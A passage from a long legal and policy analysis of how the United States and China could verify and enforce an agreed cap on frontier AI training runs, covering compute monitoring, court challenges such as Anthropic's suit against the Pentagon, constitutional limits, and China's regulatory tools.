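A Chinese inspector would be much harder to accept than an international one. Even if American officials collected the data, they could not freely share it with the Chinese government. Section 705 forbids them to disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". BIS treats all survey answers as confidential.

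A president might make that determination for a short summary, on the grounds that China would not restrain its own developers without it. The argument would be much weaker for training code or for test results that explain how a model breaks into computers. Showing controlled source code to a Chinese official in Texas would also be a deemed export to China, which BIS would have to approve.

Disclosure could also be expensive for the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. If the government promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them, it may have to pay compensation. A leading AI company's training methods could be worth billions of dollars.

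Congress would probably be hostile. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The administration's position is unclear. The administration reportedly finalized the framework for its voluntary reviews in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

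The two governments could share conclusions instead of data. Each might certify that none of its companies had exceeded 10^26 operations, and give the number and approximate size of the runs it had checked. China already collects information about models through its filing and testing system. But each government would have to trust the other's officials, and each would have a reason to overlook a violation by its own leading company. Inspectors from a third country could help, if the companies agreed to admit them.

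Rivals have accepted closer inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors worked at the gates of a private company's rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, while Americans did the same at a Soviet missile plant. They checked what left the plants without needing to study how the factories worked. Inspectors at a data center's gate could count chips as they arrived, but they would learn little about how the chips were used afterward, because a finished model can be sent out over a cable.

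### Checks from outside

Officials can learn a lot without entering a data center. Chip sales are the best place to start because few companies make or sell the most advanced chips, and BIS could survey those companies under section 705. A developer running chips of the kind described earlier at 40% of full speed would need about 7,900 of them to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. Officials could therefore mostly ignore companies with fewer chips, after checking whether they rented more or had much faster ones. Sales records would show that a company with 100,000 chips could break the cap, since it could complete more than 12 such runs in a year, but not whether it had.

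Electricity records can help find a data center that nobody has declared. The 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. The pattern of use may also help distinguish training from serving customers, because customer demand tends to rise and fall during the day, while a training run can continue at full power for weeks. A company could make the difference harder to detect by doing both at once.

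A federal energy law lets officials inspect business premises and copy records to obtain energy information, provided they follow the procedures for collecting it. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued in Texas, arguing that there was no emergency. A judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within weeks the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received.

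Aerial photographs can confirm that a large data center exists, but not what its computers are doing. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from an airplane without a warrant. The Court suggested that the government might need a warrant to use more advanced equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellites. That warning is less of an obstacle now that anyone can buy satellite images.

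Officials have to rely on the company's declarations to fill that gap, and can compare them with the other records. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips declares one training run of 9 × 10^25 operations in a 91-day quarter. The chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, and the electricity bill shows that they were busy throughout. The company says it used the remaining 2.2 × 10^26 to answer customers' questions. This may be true, but the remainder is large enough to conceal two runs at the cap, or one at twice the cap. Officials would need the company's logs, or an employee willing to talk, to find out whether the claim is true.

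Even accurate totals of computing power can fail to reveal dangerous work. Tech Policy Press notes that developers can keep a run just under a threshold, and that training after the main run can change what a model can do with relatively little computing power. Sales records and electricity bills would not reveal such changes, so an agreement meant to detect them would have to let inspectors test the model itself.

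## How a company could fight the order, and how long it would last

A developer that receives an order to stop a training run can sue in federal court within days. Its chances of winning depend heavily on which statute the order relies on, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review. Even an order that survives the lawsuit can end as soon as a new president takes office.

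### Who can sue

Federal courts hear a case only from someone with standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. A developer under an order clearly has standing, and it can usually sue without breaking the order first. Its customers have a harder time showing standing, because their injury depends partly on how the developer responds.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's software depended on Anthropic's models and that its programmers included Canadians working in Canada, whom the order barred from using the models. In its complaint, filed on June 23, Legion made claims under export and emergency law and argued that it could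 never regain the competitive ground it was losing. It said it would seek an injunction while the case proceeded.

The government could have replied that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off Legion's American staff. But the Supreme Court has allowed suits over injuries that come from another company's predictable reaction to a rule. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge emission rules for carmakers because fewer gasoline cars would mean lower fuel sales.

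Legion regained access because Commerce withdrew its remaining controls on June 30, a week after the complaint. A withdrawal like this usually makes a lawsuit moot, because the court has nothing left to block. Legion could argue that its case was not moot because Commerce had kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the no-fly list after the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Still, an agency that issues short-term orders and withdraws them under pressure can often avoid a ruling on whether they were legal.

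Rivals and campaign groups would struggle to sue over weak enforcement. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to act against a violator. If a president let a favored company exceed the cap, probably nobody could get a court to stop it.

### What a court can review

Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). It lets a court set aside an agency's action if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, for example by ignoring important evidence. A company could use the APA to challenge a Commerce allocation order under the DPA or an agency's rule under IEEPA.

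A company could not use the APA to challenge an export control. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts functions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on court review and from most of its procedural rules. Anthropic therefore could not have won simply by showing that Commerce ignored evidence that weaker models could produce the same exploit.

Courts sometimes find a way around such limits. The Pentagon's supply-chain law, for example, bars review of actions "under such authority" when officials limit what they disclose about a decision. A Lawfare analysis argues that this phrase may bar review only of the decision to withhold information. ECRA's exemption is harder to read narrowly because it covers functions under the statute in general.

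A company could still bring constitutional claims, which courts assume Congress has left open unless it clearly says otherwise. It could also argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers (an ultra vires claim). Ultra vires claims rarely succeed, and the Supreme Court has compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" in football. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not let BIS restrict exports to it over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit denied relief because the company had not shown a clear and extreme violation of the statute.

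This matters for the dispute over whether remote access to a model is an export, because a judge could think Commerce had misread the law and still might not find the misreading extreme enough to rule against it. A company would do better to point to a specific step that Congress required and Commerce skipped, such as the interagency process for identifying an emerging technology. Commerce could answer that it also based its letter to Anthropic on the rule about foreign military intelligence, which does not require that process.

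Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects courts to uphold export decisions and notes that Congress wrote ECRA broadly to give agencies room to interpret it. Judges also tend to defer because the evidence may be secret and because they have little basis for second-guessing a prediction about how a foreign army might use a product.

### How fast a court can act

A company that cannot wait for a final judgment can ask for a preliminary injunction. It must show that it will probably win and that money awarded later could not repair the harm it faces. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and to the public.

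Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon's supply-chain label show how much the timing of court rulings can vary. The company sued in two courts on March 9, 2026. A judge in San Francisco issued an injunction after 17 days and a final ruling after 171. After 30 days, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label, and it decided the case after 200.

Even a brief injunction could defeat a training cap. A developer could complete the 29-day run from the earlier example during the injunction, and a later ruling for the government could not undo the training. China might also treat suspending the cap as an American breach. The government would use both points to argue against an injunction, while the company would argue that it could lose its lead if delayed by a month.

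The injunction might free only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to block a policy for anyone outside the case. Courts have often used the APA to cancel an unlawful rule for everyone, but ECRA excludes that route. One developer could then train above an export-based limit while its rivals had to obey it until they won their own cases.

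### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

The supply-chain dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both a defense purchasing law (section 3252 of Title 10) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under FASCSA, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

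Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives several independent reasons for the ruling.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress was worried about covert acts, while Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth's ban on contractors went further, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

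The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated that conclusion but discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

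The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily and that its reasons appeared to be a pretext. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

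She also found two constitutional violations. The government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI safety. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric", and Michael had complained in his memo about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by taking away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. If Michael had asked, the company could have corrected his mistake about its access to Claude.

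The government argued that it was only choosing a supplier, a role in which courts give officials more freedom. Lin replied that a boycott reaching beyond the government's own purchases was regulation. An order to stop a training run would also be regulation, so the government could not defend it by claiming a customer's freedom.

Anthropic's victory was partial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by issuing the directive, and the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from someone else.

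The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in the FASCSA case on September 25. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", rather than "an adversary", may sabotage or manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so the Pentagon could act on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes this reading for treating an open contract term as a security threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but Judge Karen Henderson made a similar argument in dissent, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

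The majority also deferred more to the Pentagon than Lin had. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth had not exceeded any limits under FASCSA "or the Constitution". The conflict over retaliation and due process is sharper than the one over the meaning of supply-chain risk, because different statutes can explain only the latter.

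On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

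Officials enforcing an international agreement could avoid many of the Pentagon's mistakes. They could use the months of negotiations to consider milder measures, let developers respond and explain in writing why they chose 10^26 operations. That record would help before a skeptical judge like Lin, and a deferential court like the D.C. Circuit panel would probably accept it easily.

### Free speech

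The argument that code is speech comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, when the government required a license to send encryption software abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the license rules violated the First Amendment because they gave officials too much discretion over what people could publish. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before those judges could decide it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

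Despite these cases, the government can still restrict some code. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) involved a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because Congress was targeting what the program did rather than what it expressed. When a restriction is unrelated to the message, the government has to show an important interest and avoid burdening much more speech than necessary.

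Model weights are more like the code in *Corley* than the code in *Junger*. People do not read billions of numbers to learn each other's ideas, and a limit on exporting weights is meant to stop others from running the model. Training code has a stronger claim to protection because researchers do read and discuss it.

The First Amendment argument is strongest for a model's answers, because people read them and the amendment protects readers as well as speakers. But the law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. An order like the one in June, which cut people off from all of a model's answers, would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than an order requiring a filter on instructions for cyberattacks.

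A cap on training restricts computation, regardless of what the model might later output. A company could compare the cap to a limit on printing. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on large users of newspaper ink and paper, partly because it fell on only a few of the state's papers. A training cap would also fall on only a few companies. But Minnesota had singled out the press without a good reason, whereas the government could explain why the largest training runs are more dangerous.

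A neutral cap would therefore be much more likely to survive in court than an order against one outspoken developer, which would invite the retaliation claim that Anthropic won before Lin. A measure that names a company can still survive. The Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law against TikTok because the government was worried about Chinese access to users' data, a reason unrelated to what people said on the app.

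### Due process

When the government acts against a particular company, it usually owes that company notice and a chance to answer, even in a national security case. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

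The Supreme Court held in 1915 that the government can adopt a general rule without giving a hearing to everyone affected. In that case, Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing from each owner. The same principle would apply to a published cap on every developer, although the developers might argue that a rule for perhaps 15 companies is really a set of individual decisions. If BIS accused one company of exceeding the cap by miscounting its fine-tuning, that company would be entitled to respond.

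An emergency can justify the government acting before it hears a company's objections. That could help it stop a dangerous training run already under way, but its claim of an emergency would be weak after months of talks with China.

### Takings

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A company under a training cap would argue that the government had taken the use of chips worth billions of dollars.

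The closest precedent favors the government. During World War II, officials ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the owners compensation because it had not taken possession of the mines. An AI company would lose less than the mine owners did, since it could still use its chips to serve customers or train smaller models.

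If the government takes over property or destroys all its value, it normally has to pay the owner. For other restrictions, courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Under this test, the government probably wouldn't have to pay for a temporary cap. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking that required payment. An order that made one company leave its chips idle while its rivals kept training would look less fair, but the company might still lose.

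The government would have to pay if it used the company's chips for its own work. But a takings claim would not stop the order, because the usual remedy is money, and the lawsuit could take years.

### How long the order would last

A president who makes an agreement alone can generally end it alone. President Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement in his first term, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump began withdrawing again in January 2025. But ending an agreement and ending the orders that enforce it are separate steps. If a new president canceled the training cap without also withdrawing from the agreement, companies could resume training while the United States was in breach.

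| Basis for the limit | When it lapses by itself | How a new president can end it | How Congress can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or rule under ECRA | Never, unless BIS sets an end date | BIS withdraws it. | It passes a law, over a veto if necessary. |
| Order under IEEPA | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency | The president revokes it or does not renew the emergency. | It passes a resolution, which the president can veto. |
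| Allocation order under the DPA | On the order's end date, or probably when Title I expires | Commerce withdraws it. | It can simply let Title I expire. |

Agencies usually need time and a good explanation to repeal a regulation. In 2020, the Supreme Court blocked Trump's first attempt to end protection for immigrants brought to the country as children because his administration had not explained the decision adequately. An export rule is easier to abandon because ECRA exempts it from that kind of court review. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, went unenforced for 18 months before BIS formally repealed it.

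Under the National Emergencies Act, the emergency underlying the order would end on any anniversary of its declaration unless the president published a notice continuing it in the 90 days before that date. A president who disliked the cap could therefore end it by not publishing the notice.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court struck down similar arrangements in 1983, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress therefore probably could not end an AI emergency that the president still supported.

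### The case for a statute

Rozenshtein argued after the June order that if Washington wants the power to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. He objected that Commerce had sent a letter without standards, based on disputed technical facts, to a company the Pentagon was already fighting in court. A statute could set the test for a dangerous model, give the developer a deadline to respond and name a court to hear appeals. It would also survive a change of president unless Congress repealed it, though a president could enforce it weakly.

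Days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. He went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside the laboratories, and letting the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Existing powers are weakest on the last two measures because both concern what a company does on its own premises. Amodei does not support a general pause.

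David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies using regulation to protect themselves from competition. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival can, and a leading developer might welcome rules that slow down everyone behind it. This is a serious objection to testing duties that apply to small developers, or to standards that the largest companies write, but it is weaker against a limit that begins at 10^26 operations, which would mostly restrict Anthropic and its largest competitors.

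## How China makes its own companies comply

A president who wants to limit American AI companies has to find a statute and expect a lawsuit, but China's leaders seldom worry about either. Ministries can issue binding rules under very general laws, and officials often get what they want from a company by calling its managers to a meeting. It is less clear whether officials would keep enforcing a limit against companies they also want to succeed, and whether Americans could tell if they stopped.

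### Who approves an agreement

Under China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties and agreements with foreign states. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. It must vote on any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. No Chinese law gives a company the right to train a model as large as it likes, so a training cap probably would not require a vote for that reason.

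The cap might still need ratification under regulations from 2022, which, according to the State Council of China, list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee. The regulations also require officials to report a treaty to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests. The Party's decision matters most, because the Standing Committee almost never rejects something the Party leadership has approved. Ratification takes time, but it is therefore much less likely to fail than a vote in the US Senate.

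A political commitment needs none of these steps. Xi's promises on AI at the 2026 summits appear to have been commitments of this kind.

### Why the text alone does not bind a company

China's constitution does not settle whether a treaty becomes domestic law. Chinese courts have sometimes relied on treaties directly. China Justice Observer describes a custody dispute involving surrogacy in which a Shanghai court found no Chinese law on the point and relied on the Convention on the Rights of the Child. But to punish a company for a large training run, a regulator would need a Chinese rule that forbids it, much as American officials need a statute under *Medellín*.

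*Human Rights Treaty Implementation in China* (2010) finds that China's legislature implements human rights treaties by adopting laws that repeat part of a treaty's content, normally without mentioning the treaty. Ji writes in *China and Global Environmental Governance* that China's rules on foreign relations are scattered across hundreds of legal texts. An American negotiator might therefore struggle to find the Chinese document that implements a training cap, or to confirm that one exists. The agreement could solve this by requiring each government to send the other the text of its orders.

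### How a promise becomes an order

Ministries usually regulate AI through "measures", published rules that apply nationwide. They can act faster by issuing a notice. On August 30, 2021, for example, the agency that licenses video games told companies to limit children to one hour of online play on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The limit took effect two days later.

When no law or State Council regulation applies, a Chinese ministry can impose only small fines, generally up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Beijing would need to put a cap on training in one of these instruments for fines to deter violations. In practice, losing permission to operate is a bigger threat to companies than fines.

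Officials also give instructions that they never publish. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one of NVIDIA's AI chips. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three months after the meeting, the government published draft export rules that were milder than a general limit on foreign access.

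Informal guidance helps a government move quickly or keep its options open. It is much less useful to a foreign partner, because the partner cannot read instructions that officials give orally in meetings.

### Filing a model before the public can use it

China's main AI rules apply to services for the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey, traces them to March 2022, when regulators began requiring companies to file certain recommendation algorithms. A company must file and assess its service's security if the service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilization". In January 2023, rules on synthetic images, audio and text extended the filing duty to more companies, including those that supply the technology to others.

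The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A developer planning a public chatbot applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, submits a security assessment and waits for the agency's national office to complete the filing. The law treats this as a filing, not a license, but the company cannot properly launch the service without it.

A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The developer checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, ethnic discrimination and stealing trade secrets, but none concerns the number of operations used in training.

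MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 by October 31, 2026. By then, local offices had also registered 955 applications that use a model someone else has filed. Regulators completed 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 they completed in all of 2025.

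This system could enforce a delay before public release with very little change. The CAC would add the agreed tests to its assessment and refuse to complete a filing until the waiting period ended. The system could not enforce a training cap this way, because the Interim Measures exclude companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could train a model above the cap and, without ever filing it, use it internally to build the next one.

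During an inspection under the Interim Measures, a provider that offers its service to the public must explain where its training data came from, how much it used and how its algorithm works. Officials could also ask about computing power, although the measures do not mention it.

### The Cybersecurity Law and its penalties

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. It mentions AI for the first time, in an article that supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no limit on training and has no penalty of its own. According to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), China still lacks a general AI law, although its planning agency was speeding up work on one in July.

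The amendments raised the maximum fine for the worst security failures and for failing to stop banned content to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. A fine that size would be trivial to Alibaba or ByteDance, but regulators can also suspend a business, close its app or revoke its license, which would hurt it much more.

Chinese regulators have shown that they will act against a large company. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under several data laws. The app stayed out of the stores for 18 months, until January 2023. A Chinese developer considering breaking a cap would probably worry more about a similar removal than about the maximum fine in the Cybersecurity Law.

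### Summonses and orders to correct

Regulators usually begin with milder steps. They summon a company's managers, criticize them and set a deadline for correcting the problem. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (李, 2026) describes the first phase of a national campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026. By early July, regulators had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Their targets included unfiled models, and they removed nine open-source datasets. Officials in Guangdong used summonses alongside inspections.

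The second phase dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改* (2026) reports that regulators also pressed the companies behind four leading chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot) to inspect their own services.

Companies often comply before anyone punishes them. In April the CAC introduced rules on chatbots that imitate people and form emotional bonds with users. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba chose to switch off their customized agents by July 15, the day the rules took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, although users protested at losing their chat histories.

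These cases are good evidence that Beijing can change what the public sees within weeks. They are weaker evidence about training, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether a chatbot feature has been removed, something anyone with a phone can do.

### Chips, electricity and the Party

Beijing can best control a training run through hardware. Its instruction about NVIDIA's chips shows it can tell private companies what to buy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Officials wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, but they could use the same influence to keep chips from a developer that broke a cap.

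Chinese authorities also approve large data centers. Under rules from 2023, a project that will use 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year generally needs an energy review before construction. A run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier example uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours, so a site built for such runs would need approval. But as in the United States, officials could not tell from the electricity meter what the chips were computing.

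The Party and the state can also monitor and influence companies from the inside. The Party's charter calls for a branch in any organization with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. The state also holds small stakes with special rights in some companies. In 2021 a company linked to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its three-person board. A director or Party secretary could hear about a large training run long before the company files anything about it. It is hard to know how often they influence technical decisions, since companies rarely discuss it.

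### Controls on exporting AI

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of restricted and banned technologies. In August 2020, when Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalized recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave Beijing a say in any deal.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that exporters had to register certain transfers from that day, although the draft was open for public comment until November 15. The draft covers putting a restricted model on a server abroad but excludes access through a website, app or programming interface. The Harvard essay drew a similar distinction when it criticized Commerce's June order to Anthropic.

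Within a week, two well-known developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The companies were complying with a system that officials had not finished designing. But the controls apply to transfers abroad, so they would do no more to stop a domestic training run than American export law does.

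| Chinese tool | Does it reach a private training run? | What it can do to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and generative AI filing | Hardly, unless the company wants to offer the model to the public | Keep the model off the Chinese market |
| Cybersecurity Law | Only through duties to protect networks and data | Fine the company, suspend its business or close its app |
| Technology export controls | No | Stop it from sending model weights abroad |
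| Chip guidance and data-center approvals | Yes, before the run starts | Deny it hardware or a site |
| Summonses and Party channels | Yes, with no clear legal limit | Demand almost any change, often without a public record |

### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026, Beijing used a different power, foreign investment security review, to undo the sale of an AI company that had already left China. Manus, which makes an AI agent that can write apps and do market research, moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta bought it that December, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. While reviewing the deal, worth about $2 billion, Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus executives from leaving the country (The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI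 rivalry* (2026)).

On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, used its power to review foreign investment for security risks to prohibit Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta (ABC News, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). According to Zhou (2026) in *The Meta-Manus deal*, this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules.

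Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), but it cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

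Manus had little chance of a remedy because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, which leaves no ordinary route to court. The case also shows how far Beijing's influence extends beyond its borders when a company's founders, staff or technology come from China. But the NDRC was objecting to a foreign buyer, and it could not use investment review against a Chinese company that trained a large model with its own money.

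### What happened after China banned fentanyl as a class

China has made a comparable promise to the United States before, and it quickly carried out the promise's literal terms. At a dinner with Trump in Buenos Aires in December 2018, Xi agreed to control all fentanyl-type drugs. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. China already banned fentanyl and some of its variants by name, but a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell the new variant legally.

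On April 1, 2019, three Chinese agencies announced a new control on fentanyl-related substances as a class, effective May 1. They defined the class by chemical structure so that it would cover variants nobody had yet made. They did not need a new law because existing rules let them add substances to the list of controlled drugs. Later that year, a court in Hebei province convicted nine people of smuggling fentanyl to the United States in a case that American investigators had helped to build.

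Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to American buyers fell sharply. But Mexican criminal groups made more of the drug themselves, using precursor chemicals bought largely from Chinese suppliers. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. The pandemic and other changes in the drug market contributed to that increase, so it does not measure Chinese compliance. Still, China could keep its promise while the harm the promise was meant to reduce got worse.

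Beijing was much slower to act on precursors. In March 2022 a United Nations commission voted to control three of them under a treaty that China belongs to, but China's own controls did not take effect until September 2024. Beijing had suspended drug cooperation with Washington in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed it only after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. A House committee alleged in 2024 that China had given tax rebates to companies exporting some fentanyl-type drugs and precursors. Beijing has long said that its drug laws are strict and that the United States should reduce demand.

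An AI limit would be easier to police than chemical controls in one respect, because only a handful of Chinese companies could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. Thousands make or sell chemicals, many of which have lawful uses. But the risk of substitution would be just as serious. If the cap excluded later stages of training, developers could shift their computing power to those stages, and Beijing could truthfully report that nobody had exceeded the cap.

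### The trade truce of late 2025

The truce between Washington and Beijing worked better, at least on its own terms. In September 2025, BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended American export restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies. The rule affected many Chinese firms. In October, China greatly widened its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chips and weapons.

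On October 30, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. In November, both governments suspended restrictions for a year without asking their legislatures to vote. China's commerce ministry suspended the October controls by announcement, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule by amending its regulations.

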